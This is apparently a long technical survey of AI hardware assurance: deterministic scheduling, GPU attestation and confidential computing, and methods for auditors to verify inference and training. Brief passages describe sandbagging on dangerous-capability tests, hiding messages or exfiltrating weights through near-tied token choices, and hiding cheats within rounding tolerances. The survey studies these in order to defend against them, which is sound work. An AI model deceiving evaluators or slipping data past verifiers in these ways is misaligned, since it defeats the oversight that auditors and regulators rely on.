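Here P is the instruction that produces a number and C is the one that uses it. The t's are the cycles in which they start, d is how long P takes to produce its result, h is the number of slices between P and C, and s is the time from when C starts to when it reads its inputs.

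In one example, an addition reads its inputs one cycle after it starts, and two loads each take two cycles. One load is three slices away and the other is four. If the addition starts in cycle 16, it reads its inputs in cycle 17. The nearer load must therefore start in cycle 11 (11 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 17) and the farther one in cycle 10 (10 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 17).

Once the compiler has done this for every instruction, the running time can be calculated by counting cycles. A program of 900,000 cycles on a chip running at 900 megahertz takes one millisecond, and on the chip itself the worst case equals the best case. The method extends to several chips. Zellic explains that the times of sending and receiving are known in advance, so the chips don't need to exchange requests and replies. Co-design helps here because the designers could make the hardware predictable by relying on a compiler to control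 everything. This predictability should also make lockstep easier, since two healthy chips with the same program and inputs should produce the same outputs in the same cycles.

### What the fixed schedule costs

The chip doesn't catch the compiler's timing mistakes. If the farther load in the example started one cycle late, the addition would read whatever was on the wire in cycle 17 and produce a wrong result without any warning. On a GPU, the program would usually just wait for the late number. Static scheduling therefore turns some timing problems into correctness problems, which makes compiler bugs even more serious than they are elsewhere.

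Finding a good schedule is also hard. Yang and colleagues recount that Groq first ran Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, at 100 tokens per second, and that its engineers needed three months of hand-tuning to reach 300 on the same hardware. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an automatic search without hints found no schedule for a matrix multiplication of 32 blocks in the time allowed. Their language, TauLang, lets programmers fix a few of the times in the schedule and leaves the rest to the compiler. With these hints, the search handled 1,636 blocks. TauLang also rejects some impossible schedules before the program runs, such as one that reads a value before the program has finished writing it. They tested TauLang on a simulated TSP-like machine, not on Groq's chips.

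A fixed schedule handles varying work badly. In DeepSeek-V3, each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, and nobody knows which ones until the program runs. If 32 tokens arrive together, each expert gets one on average, but all 32 might go to the same expert. When every expert's weights stay on their own chip, a schedule that works for all inputs has to reserve room for 32 tokens at each expert, 32 times the average load. The alternative is to drop tokens that don't fit, which changes the answer. Any guaranteed time limit has to allow for the worst case, but a GPU can use the spare time for other work.

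The other drawback is limited memory, because Groq keeps data on the chip to avoid the variable delays of external memory. Groq's slides (2022) give the capacity as 220 megabytes, and an independent comparison, *Tricking AI chips into Simulating the Human Brain* (2023), gives 230. The two figures probably agree, since 220 megabytes counted in powers of two is about 231 million bytes. At one byte per weight, Llama 2's 70 billion weights would fill about 300 of these chips, whereas a single Jalapeño has room for all of them. In return, the TSP can move 80 terabytes per second within the chip. The memory limit matters less in a car, where an image-recognition network with 25 million weights would take up about a tenth of one chip.

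### What carries over to data centres

Static scheduling has already reached data centres, though more for speed than safety. Yang and colleagues report that Nvidia bought Groq's assets for $20 billion and introduced a rack-sized system that works like the TSP. Nvidia promotes its Groq 3 chip for "fast, predictable token generation". The compiler can fix the time for each step of the model, but not the time a request spends waiting or the number of tokens in the answer. At 300 tokens per second, a 300-token answer takes one second and a 3,000-token answer takes ten. An operator who needs a guaranteed response time therefore also has to limit the length of answers and the number of requests.

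Fault detection carries over better. ByteDance's checks on matrix multiplication and the duplicated query and key calculations in *TrainSDC* are forms of selective protection. Data centres also have an advantage over cars, because another server can take over from a faulty one. If a fault is detected while a model is answering a question, the operator can discard the answer and rerun the question on another server, as long as the model hasn't already acted on it.

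The certification rules apply least to AI outside the vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover the development of such AI elements, although developers may use it as a reference where their own field has no guidance. A car that uses a language model in a data centre therefore depends on hardware that the car's safety documents may not cover in detail. Diagnostic coverage would also not account for harmful answers, the most familiar problem with language models, because they can occur on chips that work perfectly.

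Language models also make it harder to decide what to protect. Doran and Veljanovska could single out the stop sign because they knew in advance which output was dangerous to get wrong, and an octagon is easy to check. In a written answer, losing the word "not" can reverse the meaning, and no simple test will detect the loss. Engineers can still duplicate the calculations most sensitive to faults, but they can't assume that errors in the rest are harmless.

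## What can a chip prove about itself and the software it runs?

Someone who rents a GPU in another company's data centre can't physically inspect the server, but can use attestation instead. The device signs a statement about its identity and the software loaded on it, which the customer compares with values the vendor has published. A passing result shows that a genuine chip started with approved firmware in a known configuration, but not which model ran afterwards or whether the answers were right. Some developers are extending attestation to models.

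### From a fused key to a signed report

Attestation relies on two standard tools from cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and changing even one bit of the file gives a different fingerprint. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

Much of Nvidia's design is undocumented. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it for the H100, partly by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip. It works as follows:

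1. **Identity.** During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique private key into the chip's fuses and issues a certificate for the matching public key. No software can read or change the private key. The key and the small protected circuit that uses it are the GPU's root of trust.
2. **Start-up.** Code built permanently into the chip runs first. It checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware and measures it, which means computing its hash. Only then does that firmware run. Altered firmware can't hide its own measurement, because the chip takes the measurement first.
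3. **Signing key.** The chip combines its fused secret with the firmware's measurements to produce a second key, so different firmware gives a different key. The first key signs a certificate for the second.
4. **Report.** The second key signs a report of 64 records, which contain hashes of components such as firmware and configuration. The report also identifies the driver and firmware versions.
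5. **Verification.** The verifier checks a chain of five certificates that ends at Nvidia, and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them. It then downloads Nvidia's reference values for those versions and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means failure.

The verifier also sends a random number with its request, and the signed report must contain that number. This stops anyone from reusing an old report.

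### The standards behind the reports

Nvidia's driver and GPU communicate through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard from the industry body DMTF. SPDM lets one component request certificates and measurements from another, and then set up an encrypted session with it.

The two sides have to agree on a key over a connection that the data centre's owner can read. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which is easiest to follow with tiny numbers. Both sides start with the public numbers 5 and 23. The driver picks the secret number 6 and sends the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The GPU picks 15 and sends the remainder for 5¹⁵, which is 19. Each side then combines the number it received with its own secret:

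19⁶ mod 23 = 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2

Both sides compute the same shared secret, 2, which was never sent over the connection. With realistically large numbers, an eavesdropper can't feasibly work out the secret. On an H100, the driver and GPU derive 44 keys from the shared secret for different kinds of traffic.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a general architecture for remote attestation in 2023. It defines the roles that such a system needs:

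| Role | Task | For an Nvidia GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The GPU |
| Endorser | Certifies the device's key | Nvidia |
| Reference value provider | Publishes the expected measurements | Nvidia |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the expected values | Nvidia's online service or the customer's own software |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | For example, a developer deciding whether to send its model |

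The architecture allows a different organisation to fill each role, but Nvidia makes the attester, fills the next two roles and offers a service for the fourth.

Caliptra is an open design for the root of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started the project so that chip makers could build the same publicly documented block into different processors. The block holds the device's identity and measures the first firmware to run.

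### What confidential computing protects

Nvidia developed GPU attestation for confidential computing, which protects data from the owner of a machine while the machine is processing it. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain how it works in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. The customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory an Intel or AMD processor protects from the data centre's own software. The GPU can't read that memory directly, so the driver encrypts the data and places it in a shared buffer, from which the GPU copies and decrypts it. Results return the same way. Each message carries a tag that exposes tampering, and both sides count messages so that a repeated one fails verification.

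Sources disagree about whether Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that they do, unlike the H100, whereas *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) says that a firewall blocks outside access to the memory but its contents are not encrypted. Nvidia's white paper fits the second account better, since it describes the GPU decrypting data as it enters protected memory. But Yin and Wang rely partly on an analysis of the H100, so the question isn't fully settled for Blackwell.

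The customer needs a signed report from the CPU as well as the GPU, because the virtual machine holds the data before the GPU does and also configures the GPU. The CPU's report includes a measurement of the virtual machine's software at launch. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the company's online service checks the two reports together before the customer sends any secrets to the machine.

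Each generation has extended this protection to more GPUs. On Hopper, which includes the H100, a customer can use it across a whole server of eight GPUs. Attestation covers the GPUs and the switches between them, but data moves between the GPUs unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts those links for up to eight GPUs, which required new software as well as new chips. In the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user found that the links did not appear in confidential mode, and a later post confirmed that they worked with a newer driver. NVIDIA says its newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, protects 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and their connections as a single unit.

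Larger systems also have more parts to attest. On an eight-GPU B300 server, Yin and Wang found that a customer could verify the virtual machine and the GPUs, but could not verify the program that sets up the links between GPUs or the routes it gives the switches. In a conference talk, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) said a verifier has to know that all the reports come from parts of the same system. Otherwise, someone could substitute a component or pass on a genuine report from another machine. They also mentioned inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policy.

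### The cost in speed

Confidential mode barely slows arithmetic. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed. The delays come from moving data and commands between the CPU and GPU, or between GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that submitting a kernel to a B200 took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 normally. In a test program that submitted about 181 kernels per step, each step took 2.4 times as long. Recording the whole step in advance, so that the GPU could replay it as one unit, reduced the slowdown to 4 per cent.

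| Source | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Qwen model with 397 billion weights on a B300 server | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Model with 229 billion weights on four or eight B200s, tuned software | 1.5% or about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, full recording and patched software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | 10–13% |
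| Yin and Wang | Four models on one B300, before fixes | 13–27% |

All these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing, and Yin and Wang mostly ran each test once. Nvidia advertises 98 per cent of normal performance, but the losses across its 14 settings average about 3.9 per cent. Still, the sources agree that most of the large losses in inference come from software and are avoidable.

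Some of that software was tuned for ordinary GPUs. By default, vLLM copies out one step's tokens while it prepares the next step. In confidential mode the copies have to wait for one another, so this overlap wastes time. When Yin and Wang switched the overlap off, one model's output rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 outside confidential mode.

Confidential mode also makes a machine harder to study. It disables the GPU's performance counters, because they could reveal what a program is doing, and makes some of the GPU's timers unreliable. Serving software uses those timers to choose the fastest kernel, so turning on confidential mode could change which kernel runs and therefore the last digits of the results.

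### What a passing report leaves out

The compiler bug that made Claude drop its most probable token would not have caused an attestation failure, because the bug was not in the chip's firmware. A GPU with an adder slowed by age could also pass attestation, since its key, firmware and settings would be unchanged. An auditor would need another method, such as rerunning the computation, to check the arithmetic.

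The GPU's report describes firmware and configuration, but not the model weights, data and kernels that a customer loads later. The CPU's report can cover more, because it measures the virtual machine's software. But that measurement is a hash, which only identifies the software. If the serving software is secret, an auditor can tell whether it has changed since last week, but not what it does.

NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so a report can't rule out a break-in an hour later. Approved software may also have flaws. Gu and colleagues cite a series of vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's virtual machine protections that required firmware updates. A verifier therefore also needs rules about which versions are too old to accept.

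### Linking a report to a model

Developers can link attestation to a model by controlling the key that decrypts the model's weights. In NVIDIA's reference design, the weights arrive encrypted, and a program called a key broker releases the key only after the server passes attestation. This assures the developer that the weights will be decrypted only in an approved environment, but an auditor can't tell from this which model the developer encrypted.

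*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a proposed standard from the company OPAQUE for tying a model's weights to particular hardware. The standard's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips, so it doesn't yet show that the method works in practice.

Publishing the serving software would make its measurement more useful. The Canadian AI company Cohere plans to publish the software for its Model Vault service so that auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak customers' data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). If compiling the published code always produces the same file, auditors can compare that file's hash with the one in the attestation report.

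A similar method could verify a safety evaluation. An open program inside the protected machine would hash the weights, run the model on test questions, and sign a statement containing the score and the hashes of the weights and questions. A regulator could then trust the score without seeing the weights. To show that users get the same model, the server that answers them would have to attest to the same hash of the weights. The compiler and settings would also need to match, since they can change a model's behaviour.

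In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose adding an open-source processor to AI chips that could support such evaluations. It would sit between the accelerator and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, and could monitor all data entering or leaving the accelerator. They warn that a developer might train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which would make the signed score authentic but misleading. Checking for such training without exposing the developer's secrets would be very difficult.

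### Who has to be trusted

Attestation shifts some trust from the data centre to the vendor. Nvidia issues the GPU's identity, signs its firmware and publishes the reference values. If Nvidia signed firmware with a hidden weakness and published matching values, the GPU would pass every check. A thief or government that gained control of Nvidia's signing and publishing systems could do the same.

Outsiders can inspect only part of the system. Gu and colleagues tried to read roughly 4.2 million register locations on an H100 in confidential mode. Almost all returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and Nvidia has not fully documented these registers publicly. They also found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves some information about them exposed. They could not fully assess the path that customers' own programs use, because Nvidia's software for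 that path is closed-source. They reported their findings to Nvidia, and their slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* still call the technology "a major step forward".

An open root of trust would help. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Petrie and colleagues recommend Caliptra or OpenTitan, a similar project, for their extra processor. But the root of trust is only a small part of the chip, and the rest of the firmware could stay secret. An open design also can't prove that the factory followed it, and someone still has to issue the keys and sign the firmware. Petrie and colleagues therefore want all parties to be able to monitor the supply chain.

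The way a developer deploys a model also affects whom an auditor has to trust. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets AI developers protect their models on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres. Nvidia says that developers using it don't need to trust the infrastructure's owner while the system runs, but still need to trust their own host software and administrators. This suits a developer worried about theft, but is less useful to someone auditing the developer, who would need separate evidence about the developer's host software.

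Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated some protections of this kind. Nvidia's guarantees cover basic physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between the CPU and GPU, but exclude sophisticated ones and denial of service, such as an operator cutting off the power. A customer who trusts a cloud company not to tamper with its own servers may accept these exclusions. They matter more in an agreement between governments, because the country under inspection may own the data centre and have years to attack the chips.

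## Can an auditor check a computation by running it again?

Suppose a company promises to serve a particular open model with 16-bit weights. An auditor sends the company a question, runs the promised model on another machine with the same question, and gets a slightly different answer. Rounding could explain the difference, because the two machines may add numbers in different orders. There could also be a bug, or the company could be saving money by serving a smaller model or by quantising the promised one (storing its numbers in fewer bits).

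An auditor who has the weights and knows how the company ran them can usually tell these cases apart. Closed models are harder to check, and researchers have verified training only on models far smaller than the leading ones.

The problem is practical. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies that serve Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Some companies' versions were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to the reference version in how they called outside tools.

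### Making every run identical

If all honest runs give the same bits, any difference is evidence of a fault or fraud. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe a service that works on this principle:

1. The customer's request fixes the model, the software package, the type of GPU, the driver version, the rule for choosing tokens and the random seed.
2. The operator, the company that runs the model, signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the answer. It also publishes an encrypted copy of both.
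3. For a limited time, anyone may challenge the answer. A committee of verifiers then runs the request again on the same type of GPU, inside protected machines that keep the customer's text private.
4. If fewer than two thirds of the committee get the same answer byte for byte, the operator loses a deposit.

Cheating loses money on average when

(1 − p) × G < p × S

where p is the chance of a challenge, G is the gain from cheating and S is the deposit. If a false answer gains the operator $1 and the deposit is $999, verifiers need to check only slightly more than one answer in a thousand.

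Alves and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts on two separate H100 servers, and all 10,000 runs matched. Runs on an A100 never matched those on an H100, because the scores differed by about one part in ten million. The deterministic kernels reached 95 to 98 per cent of the speed of Nvidia's standard library. That figure covers only the kernels, and the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang have slowed busy servers much more.

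Alves and colleagues' claim that honest operators never lose their deposits is true only if the hardware works. During testing, faulty memory made results vary until the engineers turned on error correction. Error correction would not help with a slow adder, so an honest operator with a defective GPU could still fail a challenge.

An auditor who doesn't own the right GPU could in principle emulate it on an ordinary processor. Badash and colleagues have done this for matrix multiplication, but not yet for a complete model.

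### Sharing the random seed

Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, measures how far each token is from the one the auditor's copy of the model would have chosen, so the two runs don't have to produce identical numbers.

Above temperature zero, many serving programs, including vLLM, pick a token by adding a random number to each token's score and choosing the highest total. An auditor with the same seed can generate the same random numbers. Here is an example with a vocabulary of three tokens at temperature 1:

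| Token | Auditor's score | Probability | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 2.00 | 56% | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| no | 1.50 | 34% | 0.58 | 2.08 |
| maybe | 0.20 | 9% | 0.90 | 1.10 |

Without the seed, none of these tokens would look suspicious. Even "maybe" should come up about once in eleven tries. With the seed, the answer should be "yes". The Token-DiFR score is

highest total − total for the token the provider returned

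If the provider returned "yes", the score is 0. For "no" it is 0.02, which a small rounding difference could explain, but for "maybe" it is 1.00, which is much harder to explain that way. At other temperatures, the software multiplies the random numbers by the temperature before adding them. The method also caps very large scores so that a few rare tokens don't dominate the average.

The auditor feeds the provider's whole answer through the model at once, so a mismatch at one token doesn't invalidate the comparison of later tokens. Checking an answer this way is typically three to five times faster than generating it.

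More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly between honest set-ups. But a slightly altered model also chooses the expected token most of the time, often in over 95 per cent of cases, so the auditor has to average the scores over many tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues report the results as AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from an altered model scores higher than a batch from an honest one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. For a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation with an AUC of 0.9993. An auditor also has to avoid accusing honest providers, so the researchers calculated a stricter version that counts only thresholds with false alarms below 1 per cent:

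| Change to the Qwen model | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit storage of earlier tokens' vectors | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Normal differences between the A100 and H200 GPUs in the honest comparison group hid the temperature change. When the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. The researchers also had to decide what counted as honest, and they left Hugging Face software out of the main results because, for this model, it differed from vLLM about as much as the 8-bit storage did.

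A simpler test measures how probable the provider's tokens are on average and needs no seed. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by adjusting the temperature of a quantised model until the average looked right, but Token-DiFR still detected the quantisation. In another version of their method, the provider sends compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values, which detects 4-bit weights within about two tokens. However, this shows only that the fingerprints match the text, so a provider could write any text, run it through the correct model and send valid fingerprints.

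At temperature zero no seed is needed, so auditors can already test public services. In November 2025, the researchers collected about 500,000 tokens from each of five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's results were close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. Results from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference, so a large difference doesn't prove that a provider is serving a worse model. A dishonest provider could also keep the difference small by using the full model only for requests at temperature zero.

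### Proving a random sample of answers

Token-DiFR needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. Verifiable computation lets a provider show that it carried out an agreed calculation without revealing the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs do this using mathematics alone, but they are slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model. At that rate, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that newer systems prove a whole answer at once, which avoids repeating work for every token.

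Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, reduce the cost by asking for proof of only a few answers:

1. The provider publishes a hash of its full-precision model, so it can't switch to another model later without detection.
2. For every request, it records the scores behind each choice of token and gives the user a hash of that record. A shorter version of the record takes up about a kilobyte per token.
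3. The auditor sends requests that look like any other user's, and asks for proof only after receiving the answers.
4. The provider recomputes each audited answer in 32-bit arithmetic, following the same choices of token, and proves how far the recorded scores are from the recomputed ones.

One measure of this distance is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. For example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) are 0.1 apart. With Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017 per cent of tokens in honest 16-bit runs, 1.7 per cent in 8-bit runs, and 11 per cent when the researchers substituted an 8-billion-weight Llama model.

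The check caught between 1.3 and 10.3 per cent of individual 8-bit answers, depending on the model and the questions, and between 42 and 99 per cent of answers from smaller substitute models. Low detection rates can be enough if the auditor makes many requests. Suppose a provider cheats on a tenth of requests and the check catches 1 per cent of the false answers. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, the auditor needs

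ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000 requests

Guo and colleagues estimate that the check wrongly flags fewer than one honest answer in 100,000. The estimate comes from a statistical model of rare events, because they tested only a few thousand honest answers and saw no false alarms. To be safe, they propose rejecting a provider only if at least four of 3,000 daily audits fail. A provider that cheats on a tenth of requests would then have about a 35 per cent chance of being rejected each day, and about a two-in-a-million chance of lasting a month. By the same calculation, a provider that cheats on only one request in a hundred would have a better than 99 per cent chance of lasting the month.

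The method is therefore suited to detecting cheating that saves money across many requests. Guo and colleagues assume that the provider cheats to save money, and they exclude a provider willing to spend more to serve an altered model. Someone who changed the answers given to a few chosen users could escape notice.

Recording the scores reduced throughput by 0.3 to 1.0 per cent. Recomputing an answer for an audit took 400 to 900 times as long as generating it. At 900 times, 3,000 audits a day would take as much machine time as generating 2.7 million answers. That is a small load for a service with a billion requests a day, but impractical for one with a million.

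Guo and colleagues say that their method doesn't need trusted hardware, but their prototype did the recomputation in a machine protected by Intel's TDX, so an auditor would have to trust Intel's protections. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace TDX, but the measured speeds would no longer apply.

### What providers and chip makers would have to disclose

| | Exact reproduction | Token-DiFR | IMMACULATE |
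|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the provider | Deterministic kernels, 2–5% slower in EigenAI | Almost none | Up to 1% of throughput, plus the proofs |
| Work for the auditor | A full run of each answer | One fast pass over each answer | Sending requests and checking proofs |
| What the auditor needs | Weights, seed, software version and the same type of chip, or an emulator | Weights, seed and the rule for choosing tokens | A hash of the model, and the proofs |
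| What the auditor must trust | Own hardware, or EigenAI's committee | Own copy of the model and choice of threshold | Intel's protections, in the prototype |
| What it can detect | Any change to the output | Changes that affect many tokens | Cheaper models or formats used for many requests |

Some of these disclosures would be easy. vLLM already lets users set a seed for each request, and the code that chooses tokens is usually only a few dozen lines long. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that companies serving open models agree on a standard version of this code. They have not tested their method with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and a larger one checks them. In that case, the provider would have to record how it accepted or replaced each token.

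Exact reproduction requires the most from hardware makers. Auditors need access to the same chips, old versions of the drivers and libraries, and a way to switch off operations whose order of addition varies. A company that spreads its traffic over GPUs, TPUs and other accelerators would also have to record which type produced each answer. If a company uses a chip it makes only for itself, auditors would need access to its data centre or a documented model of the chip's arithmetic.

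### Can a cheat hide inside the tolerance?

Badash and colleagues object that methods that tolerate small differences lack formal guarantees. A malicious provider might make harmful changes small enough to pass as rounding error.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets a limit on the acceptable error for each operation in a model, such as one matrix multiplication. If an auditor disputes an answer, the two sides repeatedly divide the calculation into parts until they find a single operation they disagree on. Recomputing that operation settles the dispute.

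How much a cheat can change without being caught depends on how the limits are set. As in the checksum test for faulty chips, the worst-case rounding error, where every error pushes the result in the same direction, grows in proportion to k, the number of values in the sum. If the errors behave randomly and partly cancel out, a limit with 4√k in place of k holds more than 99.9 per cent of the time. For a sum of 4,096 values, this reduces the factor from 4,096 to 256. TAO can also set limits using the differences measured between four types of GPU, which in language models were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

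The researchers then played the part of a cheating provider that knew all the limits. They used an optimisation method to find small changes throughout the model that would together make it choose a particular wrong answer without breaking any limit. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, which depended on how unlikely the wrong answer had been to begin with:

| Limit | Qwen3-8B, a language model | BERT-large, classifying text |
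|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 6.4–12.6% | 14.6–58.6% |
| Errors partly cancel | 0.6–2.4% | 0% |
| Three times the measured differences | 0% | 0% |

The measured limits also caused no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs. This answers much of the objection, at least for this kind of attack. The evidence is still limited, since an attack with a true success rate of about 0.2 per cent could fail in all 1,250 attempts per model, and a better attack might succeed more often. All the tests used 32-bit numbers, whereas most services use 16 bits or fewer, where honest runs differ more. TAO's theoretical limits also assume that chips follow IEEE 754, which matrix units usually don't for the shorter formats.

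When two tokens are nearly tied, the provider still has a little freedom. In the three-token example, it could choose either "yes" or "no" and blame rounding. It can't save much money this way, but it could use the choices to hide a message in its answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) studies whether someone could smuggle out a model's weights like this, and concludes that verification can limit the hidden channel but not remove it. Requiring exact reproduction removes this freedom, as long as the seed and the software are fixed in advance.

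### Checking a training run

Training is harder to verify because a large run can occupy thousands of chips for months, and no auditor can afford to repeat it. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) add in *SciCheck* that two honest runs with different random starting weights produce different but equally valid models. A short stretch of training is much easier to repeat, provided the auditor has the starting checkpoint and the exact data used.

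Proof-of-Learning, a method from 2021, relies on rerunning parts of the training. The trainer saves checkpoints during training, and the auditor repeats some of the steps between them. Later research showed that a dishonest trainer could create a record that passed the check using fewer resources than honest training.

In SciCheck, the trainer must publish a hash covering each epoch's checkpoints before anyone knows which segments the auditor will replay. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.) If a share s of the segments is fabricated and the auditor replays k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is at least

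1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If an auditor replays 30 randomly chosen segments, the chance of catching at least one fabricated segment is 96 per cent when a tenth of the run is fabricated, but only 0.3 per cent when one segment in 10,000 is. Random replay is therefore good at finding skipped training but poor at finding one brief, deliberate change. The formula also covers only completely fabricated segments, not small changes within the tolerance.

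Nguyen and colleagues tested three small networks with between 100,000 and 500,000 weights. Their system wrongly rejected up to 4.4 per cent of honest runs. The system also compares summary statistics from the run with those of honest training, but only replay exposed a fabricated run that copied genuine statistics. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mainly because the auditor also trains a reference model. The replay itself took less than 1.5 seconds per submission.

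In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) verified the training of language models with up to 2.02 billion weights. Their software records a fingerprint of the weights before and after every step, along with hashes of the data and of the optimiser's internal state. The fingerprint after one step must match the one before the next, so a trainer can't secretly swap the weights between steps. The software also replays about 1 per cent of steps on the trainer's own GPUs. An auditor can then check the record on an ordinary processor.

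This increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent for the largest model, which ran on two GPUs. The system almost always detected training data that had been added, removed or substituted in the amounts that earlier research had found necessary to poison a model. Liu and Sharma also tried to alter a finished model without changing its fingerprint, but every meaningful change to its behaviour was detectable.

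The weak point is the software that signs the record, because it runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't copy or modify it. A research group may have little reason to try, but a company or government with a lot at stake might try.

Other systems make different compromises. In *OVIG* (2026), a committee replays random parts of an outsourced training job, and the company doing the training gets paid only if every replayed part falls within a measured tolerance. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) deals with fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, when the weights are secret. The customer chooses which layers and steps to check, and a protected machine recomputes them.

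Zero-knowledge proofs would require less trust, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls proving training "substantially harder" than proving inference. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove each update of a model with 10 million weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* suggests starting with fine-tuning methods that change only a small add-on to the model. It also describes a proof that takes less computation and certifies how well a finished checkpoint performs on inputs an auditor chooses. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the length of the training run, but the proof doesn't show how the trainer produced the checkpoint.

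These experiments are much smaller than the training runs of leading models. DeepSeek-V3 has more than 300 times as many weights as Liu and Sharma's largest model, and it trained on about 1,000 times as many GPUs. Exact replay may still be possible on large clusters, since ByteDance already makes all its production training bitwise reproducible with almost no loss of speed. An auditor would probably need a cluster with a similar layout.

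Hardware faults would complicate such an audit. Silent errors affect a large run every week or two, so even an honest trainer's record would contain a few steps that healthy chips can't reproduce. An auditor would have to excuse occasional mismatches to avoid rejecting honest runs, and a dishonest trainer could then pass off a few falsified steps as hardware faults.

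## Could an AI chip be built to limit how it is used?

Some researchers want AI chips that would report or prevent forbidden uses directly, whereas rerunning a computation can expose a broken rule only afterwards. These features, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, are parts of a chip or its firmware that let others monitor, verify or limit the chip's use. Engineers could probably build them, but the stronger versions exist only as designs and simulations and would take years to reach most data centres. It is also unclear what such a chip should measure and who should control it.

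### Twenty mechanisms

In April 2026, Ansari sorted the existing proposals into 20 mechanisms and rated how close each one is to use. Seven monitor how people use computing power, six verify claims about it, and seven enforce rules. The table gives examples.

| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power use | On-site inspection | Export controls, closing cloud accounts |
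| Near-term | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries | Attestation for commercial clouds | Limits on cluster size, set outside the chip |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip | Proof of how a model was trained | Off-switches, remote disablement |
| Speculative | None | Training runs that need several parties' approval | Limits on links between chips, built into the chip |

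Most of the mechanisms that work now help a government supervise companies on its own territory. Cloud providers already record who rents which chips and for how long, because they bill for it. Those records are little help to a country that wants to check a rival's data centres. A treaty would depend much more on counting operations on the chip, proving how a model was trained and enforcing limits in hardware. Ansari found no working prototypes of these. Inspectors can visit a data centre, but they can't watch it continuously.

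Existing law also depends on numbers that developers report and regulators have no technical means of confirming. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second does about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ in a day, so 1,160 such chips would reach the threshold in 100 days.

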